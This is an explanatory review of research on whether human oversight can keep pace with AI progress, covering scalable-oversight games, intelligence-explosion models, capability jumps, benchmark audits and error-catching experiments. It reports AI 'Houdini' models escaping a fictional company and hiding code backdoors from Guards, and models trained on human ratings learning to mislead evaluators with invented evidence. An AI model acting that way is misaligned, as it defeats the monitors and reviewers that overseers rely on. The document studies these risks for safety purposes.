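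The length of the period matters in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's analysis of how humanity might survive. In their other two survival stories, AI becomes extremely powerful, but people either align it with human values or can reliably detect and disable misaligned systems, which they call oversight. In replies to critics, they explain that they are considering failures over thousands of years. For a 90 percent chance of surviving one thousand years, the yearly risk could average no more than about 1 in 9,500.

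Many things look dangerous over such a long period. Cappelen and colleagues themselves point out that over thousands of years, nation-states also pose a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe. A constant yearly risk poorly describes an institution that might last that long, since people would have many chances to improve it or let it decay.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories leave out a world with many superhuman systems in which the aligned ones restrain the misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story or to widen the oversight story to include it. They accept that their method gives only an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out some ways to survive, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much.

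They also offer a simple model of Dung's world. Let *a* be the chance that a superintelligent system is aligned. If there is only one such system, humanity survives with probability *a*. If there are many, a fraction *a* of them are aligned, and if they bargain, humanity keeps roughly that fraction of the resources. A risk-averse person would prefer the second case. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily anyway, and aligned ones might be weaker because safety measures reduce their performance.

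### Weaker AI that checks stronger AI

Human reviewers might keep up if AI did much of the reviewing, since the same chips could run both AI workers and AI reviewers. In scalable oversight, people use AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones they don't yet trust. Cappelen and colleagues suggest judging the prospects of scalable oversight by its track record, citing experiments by Engels and colleagues.

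The experiments use games between a "Guard", which tries to supervise, and a "Houdini", which tries to get round the supervision. Each model receives a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *H* and *G* are the two ratings. With equal ratings it wins half the time, and if its rating in the game is 400 points lower it wins about one game in eleven.

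Engels and colleagues then compared models' skill in each game with their general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected skill to be flat among models too weak to play, rise with general ability, and level off once models play as well as anyone can, as in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern. They used the ratings in four other games to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a target whose general rating was 400 points higher.

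| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a hidden killer through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five rounds | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate, but it was barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. A Guard playing at random would almost never win the other three games, so even 10 percent reflects some skill. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

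Greater capability didn't always help the Houdini more than the Guard. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability, while Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more than Guards, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Stronger models were no better at hiding the working backdoors.

The estimates in the table already allow for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next. MacAskill's hope for a series of small steps relies on such a chain. Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step, because every step has to work. In their formula, whether small steps help depends on whether the Guard or the model it checks has the advantage when the two are equally capable.

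| Advantage between equally able models | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% |
| 400 points to the Guard | 50% | 58% |

Here one point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Splitting the task in two makes failure more likely if the Guard has no advantage. Splitting helps if the Guard has a large advantage, although four steps would reduce the chance of success to 52 percent. A developer who relies on a series of small steps therefore needs supervision in which checking is easier than cheating.

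The percentages describe these games, not the chance that people will lose control of AI. The researchers told the models to deceive or escape, and writing a plausible escape plan for a fictional company is much easier than escaping a real one. They also treated the steps in a chain as independent, though a fault that one Guard misses may help the next Houdini. Because the models are from 2025 or earlier, the study is now useful mainly for its method and its finding that the balance varies between tasks.

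### AI that speeds up AI research

The review model used fixed growth rates, but AI capability could grow at an increasing rate if AI systems help to build their successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most models of this feedback loop use:

d*E*/d*t* = *kE*^*r*,

where *E* measures the ability of AI systems (or their efficiency), *k* is a constant and *r* determines how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If *r* is 1, *E* doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is greater than 1, doublings come faster and faster, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

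Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects growth to become infinite. He argues that even approaching infinity is harder than the equation suggests, because real improvements come in steps. Each step takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and he proves that growth cannot reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are instead 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then doubles every three months. This is still extremely fast,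 but people have a definite number of generations to inspect.

Ord thinks such feedback could still be very dangerous, because it would probably speed up capability more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's response. Larger jumps in capability between released models could also deprive people of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do.

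Many models of the loop treat AI as a workforce. If researchers find a way to run AI twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In a version that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden published in 2025, people and AI divide the work, and AI does a larger share as it becomes more efficient. The model therefore doesn't need to assume that companies replace all their human researchers at once.

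MacAskill's best guess is that feedback of this kind will compress three to five years of AI progress into one. If a company released a new model every two months during that year, each would represent six to ten months of progress at the old rate. Intermediate systems would still exist, but people would have much less time to study each one.

In the review model, four years at the original pace would reduce the reviewed share of tasks to 1 in 256. If AI output grew by the same amount in a single year, the share would fall to 1 in 2,048, because review capacity would have doubled once instead of four times. AI reviewers could reduce the difference if they improved as quickly as the systems they review.

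### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. In their model the answer is yes if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

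- the return to research, or how much efficiency increases as research effort increases, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find
- how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes as efficiency increases

They estimate the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the response of capability to efficiency from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Its data imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

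They have almost no evidence for how much each additional point on the index raises research effort, so they calculate how much it would have to. Each point would need to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Doubling efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, would then roughly double research effort, just enough to keep up the pace now that the easier improvements have been made.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the gains between two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compounding gain of about 9 percent a point. To reach 15 percent a point, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

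Even 9 percent is probably too high, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them and research needs more than engineering. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

But an average can hide a recent increase. If productivity rose by 3 percent a point over the first eight points and 15 percent a point over the last eight, it would still have nearly quadrupled overall. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

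In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published the same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also conclude that AI progress hasn't reached the threshold but is likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this conclusion, so it isn't independent confirmation. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

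Chan and colleagues use a different estimate of the return to research, from a 2025 analysis of three areas of AI research that put it between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. They calculate that if AI did all the research, the return stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

The same range would lower Cunningham and colleagues' threshold from 15 percent per point to about 13 percent with a return of 1.2, and to about 8 percent with a return of 1.9. The lower figure is slightly below the 9 percent they derive from the engineers' estimate, so their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends on a return near 1, or on the engineers having overestimated their gains.

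Chan and colleagues discuss several possible obstacles to an explosion in AI capabilities. Experiments need computing power, and the limited data suggest that this would prevent an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody knows whether they do. AI may also run short of suitable training data, or be unable to do some essential part of the research. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which would limit how quickly one generation could follow another. Developers could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

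The acceleration might also be narrow or brief. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting much better at other work. The easy gains could also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less of the research, they will have fewer chances to notice faults and will lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt its successors. But AI could speed up safety research too, and they expect defences to keep pace more easily in computer security than in biology, where people still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one.

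### What anyone has measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The second measure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

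These figures show AI taking over a large amount of work, but they don't measure how much research effort increases per point of capability, which Cunningham and colleagues need to know. A company could use AI to write 80 percent of its code and still wait just as long for the results of its experiments. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Better decisions should help research, but the percentage doesn't show by how much.

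Anthropic reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An engineer who once read every line would now have about eight times as much to read. If AI tools do most of that reading, the outcome depends on how many serious errors the tools miss.

The evidence for the quantities in these models is very uneven.

| Quantity | What the evidence shows |
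|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because they cover different parts and scales of training |
| Growth in company staff | About 2 to 3 times a year, but not all of them are researchers |
| Growth in the supply of AI chips | About 3.3 times a year |
| Capability gained from more computing power | Fairly well measured, but efficiency may not have the same effect |
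| Return to research | About 1 from growth rates, or 1.2 to 1.9 from the 2025 analysis |
| Research effort gained from more capable AI | Only indirect evidence, mostly from workers' own estimates |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI systems | No public data |
| How far extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments | One study, with inconclusive results |
| Growth in review capacity, and the rate of irreversible errors in unreviewed work | Not in either paper's model |

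OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean growth from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, so the increase is hard to judge without the starting share.

Companies could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending and how they oversee the AI systems that do the research. If those reports included how much AI work people actually check, the review model could use measured values.

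## What measured AI progress shows about sudden jumps

Researchers have measured what AI systems can do far more thoroughly than how well people check those systems. Their measurements can show whether capability has grown smoothly or in jumps, but not whether error correction is keeping up. Older technologies provide a much longer record to compare AI progress with.

### Jumps in older technologies

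AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts jumps in the history of technology. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, as it did in its work on AGI.

The researchers examined 38 trends. They called a jump "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

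| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps, since one event can cause jumps in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons.

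Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 percent, but AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to reduce this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had a big jump and guessed that about four would count as large and robust. His sample is fairer, but he relied mostly on Wikipedia entries and his own judgement. An AI Impacts investigator replied that the group had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere had listed seven of those as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

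Both counts suggest that large jumps are unusual but do happen. They are less informative about AI, because even a large jump can amount to only a few years of progress in a field that moves quickly. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the leading projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing was growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, which is too little for AI Impacts to have counted it as a jump.

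The group studied only two AI trends and found no jump of ten years ahead of trend in either. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a famous image-recognition system from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though there were just two years of earlier results for comparison.

### Planes, missiles and a very large ship

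Some of the jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily first became able to do the task being measured. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But planes couldn't compete with liners across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. One did so in 1919, after planes had been getting faster for 16 years, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

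Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it had to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the trend researchers compare it with. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in warship size, it came about 400 years early. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and compared with a curve that accounts for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

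Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that people who see a jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards.

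### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some AI researchers thought they had found sudden jumps in language models' abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, on a test of short sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

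Another test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason and proposed changes. Google later built a model called PaLM without those changes, and it did better than chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model has probability *p* of getting each digit right, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all *L* digits of an answer right is *p*^*L*. Smooth improvement on single digits can then look abrupt when only a perfect answer counts.

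| Chance of getting one step right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting 5 right in a row | 3% | 17% | 59% | 95% |
| Chance of getting 50 right in a row | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.5% | 61% |

Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct sums, and the scores rose smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the original scoring. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They created apparent emergence in image-recognition systems by scoring them more harshly. But they didn't claim emergent abilities are impossible.

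Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring without partial credit can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that larger models assigned a higher probability to the correct answer even before their scores improved. They could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

Some thresholds remained when researchers scored tests on a gradual scale. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which used exam questions and maths word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The exam tests still showed a threshold when the researchers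 scored the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Another gradual measure improved before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The scores depend on how a model spreads probability among the wrong answers as well as on how much it gives to the right one. A model that gives the right answer 30 percent gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 24, 23 and 23 percent, but wrong if one of them has 40 percent.

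*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the research, concludes that gradual scoring removes some jumps but leaves others. It also argues that an abrupt curve doesn't prove emergence, and that researchers should look for a change in how the model works inside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

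A sudden jump in a score can matter for safety even if it comes entirely from the scoring rule. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an AI that gets 90 percent of steps right almost always fails, while one that gets 99 percent right usually succeeds. People could see the danger coming by tracking the share of steps the AI gets right, but they would have to track the right steps and know roughly how many the attack needs.

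### A steady index and an abrupt test

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows fast growth without an obvious jump. These are the scores of some leading models, from two slightly different editions of Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

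The clearest break in the record of best AI scores is a change of pace in 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate, from September 2026, is 14 points a year. If the best score had kept rising at either rate after GPT-5, it would have reached 165 or 166 by the time GPT-6 Astra arrived, which puts Astra less than two months ahead of the trend.

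ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve but AI systems could hardly do when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026.

| ARC Prize's result | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the March release, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

At Epoch's rate, the index would have risen by only about seven points over the same period.

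ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on 3 September, using a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzles. This harness included OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like score. The 37-point difference shows how much a developer can gain by changing the software around a model, without training a new one. A safety test that uses a poor harness could therefore miss a capability that somebody else will soon be able to use.

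The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent is abrupt in ordinary terms, but nobody can say how many years early it came because the test had no earlier trend. Measured as odds, the same results can look like steady, extremely fast growth. The odds went from about 1 to 199 in March to 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, which is close to a doubling every three weeks in both intervals. Three results are too few to show which description is better.

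An index can rise steadily even when individual skills jump suddenly. Suppose an index averages ten skills, and each year AI goes from 0 to 100 percent on a different one. The index rises ten points a year. If one of the skills is hacking into power stations, nobody can tell from the index which year AI will learn it. Epoch's method is more sophisticated than a simple average, but a single score still can't show when each skill will arrive.

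New tests may also exaggerate how often jumps happen. Their designers want tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. This resembles the selection in AI Impacts' study. People notice the tests that AI suddenly passes and pay less attention to abilities that improve a little every year.

### Time horizons and where they stop

A time horizon has no maximum score, so it should be better for tracking progress over many years. METR published most of these estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and has since added newer models.

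| Model | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In the January data, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months, although the institute measured the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

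Whether a new model looks like a jump depends on which of these trends people extend. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling time of 89 days predicts a horizon of about 15 hours six months later, and a doubling time of 196 days predicts about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is slightly behind the first prediction and about five months ahead of the second. Using METR's March correction of the January figures would lower both predictions somewhat, but neither comparison shows anything close to a ten-year jump.

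METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours might therefore be hard to tell apart, even though the difference is more than a year of progress at recent rates. A jump could happen in that range without appearing on the chart. Measuring it would require longer tasks, and timing one skilled person on a single 200-hour task takes five working weeks.

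### Faults in the tests

The people who run these tests also have to find and repair mistakes in them. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that human reviewers had screened for faults. Developers widely used it to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the set and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

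OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes them look better than they are.

About 16 percent of the whole set is known to be faulty in this way. If the faulty checks rejected every correct solution, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most 84 percent, and its developers might think that progress had slowed when it hadn't. OpenAI looked for faults where models were failing, so it was less likely to notice checks that accepted bad solutions, which are the more dangerous kind of mistake in a safety test.

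Epoch found even more widespread errors in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult maths questions. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent in July 2025 and 97.6 percent in September 2026, but the first score is from the original set and the second is from the corrected one.

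| Measuring tool | First published | Correction or audit published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months |
| METR's January time horizons | January 2026 | March 2026, lowering recent results by up to 20% | about 2 months |

Some people may have noticed the faults earlier than these delays suggest. The delays still show that a fault can last a long time in a tool that many experts use. Conditions were also fairly good for finding mistakes, because the questions had checkable answers and didn't change to avoid scrutiny. A misaligned AI system might be harder to check on both counts. But a mistake in a maths test does little harm, and people would probably look harder for a fault that could kill someone.

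Epoch's corrections fixed Tier 4, but the test stayed useful for only about three months. By then GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of it, and Epoch declared it saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models and people needed a harder test.

### Where the threshold is

Up to September 2026, the broad measures show rapid growth and at least one lasting acceleration, but no jump that would meet AI Impacts' standard. This is evidence that general capability has not already taken off suddenly, but much weaker evidence about Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm, which could not have affected any of these scores.

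Even a perfect forecast of capability scores wouldn't locate the critical threshold. People could predict when planes would cross the Atlantic because they knew how wide it was, but nobody knows at what index score or time horizon an AI system could cause irreversible harm. That threshold depends partly on things outside the system. The same model could be containable in a world with secure computer networks and catastrophic in one where it controls most of them. People can raise the threshold by improving their defences or lower it by giving AI more authority, and neither change would appear in a capability score.

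The time people have to respond also depends on how often they look. One critic of Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. People on the shore saw a fleet arrive without having seen the small improvements that shipbuilders might have followed. Similarly, a regulator who checked ARC-AGI-3 scores only in March and September 2026 would have seen AI go from failing almost every puzzle to solving most of the test.

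## Experiments on how well people and AI assistants catch errors

Checking AI systems more often helps only if the checkers recognise errors when they see them. Researchers can test this by giving people work with known errors and counting how many they miss.

### Training on approval

Wentworth argued that training a model on human ratings favours whatever mistakes the raters overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a short program.

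Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Each group judged outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
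|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of how people judge such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were right. The evaluators weren't trying less hard either, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones.

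Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training may explain much of this result. They were trying to build on the experiment and became suspicious when their retrained models picked the same letter for about 98 percent of the questions. The software had cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), when the average passage had about 5,000. The model usually could not find the answer, and the reward system did not receive the passage at all, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

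*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer account, describes a rerun of one of the two question-answering versions with a newer model and whole passages instead of cut ones. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When the passages were cut again, accuracy was much lower, but training still didn't reduce it as it had in the original experiment, so the cuts weren't the only thing that mattered.

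Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hurried people can't check long articles either. Their results still show that a model trained against a poor check can fool people who have only a few minutes, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

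### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's mistaken advice. Shi, Christ and colleagues provide the largest recent evidence on it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was being deceptive, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a factual claim was false. They chose questions that both people and AI often get wrong. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted.

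In a study by Shi and colleagues, raters without help were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model alone was right 65.3 percent of the time. The researchers then showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.7 percent, so the help appeared harmless.

Sonnet got about 35 of every hundred questions wrong. People working alone answered about 13 of those 35 correctly, while people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions answered only about 7 correctly. The second group did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy wouldn't notice that reviewers were missing almost half of the AI errors they would have caught on their own.

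A second kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini model split each question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On one set of questions Gemini filled in 96 percent of the parts, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

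When Sonnet's first suggestion on a test of whether a model was lying was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from its list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. AI help also made people worse at recognising unsafe plans. Working alone, they identified 89.7 percent of the detailed ones, compared with 81.2 percent after seeing Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 percent with Gemini's help.

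Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They also sorted the questions by how each model did in a separate test, and the model may have advised raters differently from how it answered in that test. The raters weren't specialists, and professional AI auditors might defer less. But the pattern fits earlier work that the paper cites. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2024 that language models help people check facts except when the models are convincingly wrong. Rishub Jain and colleagues found that people relied on AI more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence without its own verdict.

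Kasneci and Kasneci argued that workplaces can make this problem worse by giving reviewers too little time or authority. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do so provide only the appearance of human control.

### Critics and debaters

An AI assistant could criticise someone else's answers instead of suggesting its own. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person chooses between them, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

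Results for debate are mixed. Among the trials that Shi and colleagues cite, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text, but Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate did help. The judges in Khan's study couldn't read the whole text, so they had more to gain from the debaters than someone who could look up the answer. When Engels and colleagues used models as judges, success against a much stronger debater was close to chance.

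*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI critics on harder work. It gave AI agents the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agent could send drafts to several AI reviewers and revise them. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

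The AI reviewers had raised many of the human authors' complaints before the authors saw the papers. One agent tried six hand-designed statistics for detecting a change in a model's data, found that none worked well and concluded that no method of that kind would. The human author called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that six failures didn't establish the conclusion.

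The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They didn't redesign the experiments, although both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble setting priorities, because they gave the most damaging criticisms about as much weight as the many minor ones listed alongside them. The agents also gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. They were much better at smaller repairs. They fixed crashing machines without help, and one found a statistical mistake that had briefly seemed to overturn its result.

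A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems, but two questions are still a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The critics' record is less impressive than it looks because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Testing whether AI critics can tell good research from bad would require some good papers.

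### Two checkers who miss the same things

A second checker is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a body of work contains 1,000 errors and each of two checkers misses 10 percent of them. The first lets 100 through. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and 10 get past both. If it misses the same errors as the first, all 100 get through.

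In most real pairs of checkers, the misses are partly correlated. If each checker misses 10% of errors and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 | 10 | 47 | 64 | 100 |

The two middle correlations in the table come from Shi and colleagues, who found 0.41 between the mistakes of people and AI, and 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies. These are mistakes on hard questions, so the table only illustrates what might happen with faults in AI work. Still, it suggests that a person could be a more useful second checker than another AI, even if both are equally accurate.

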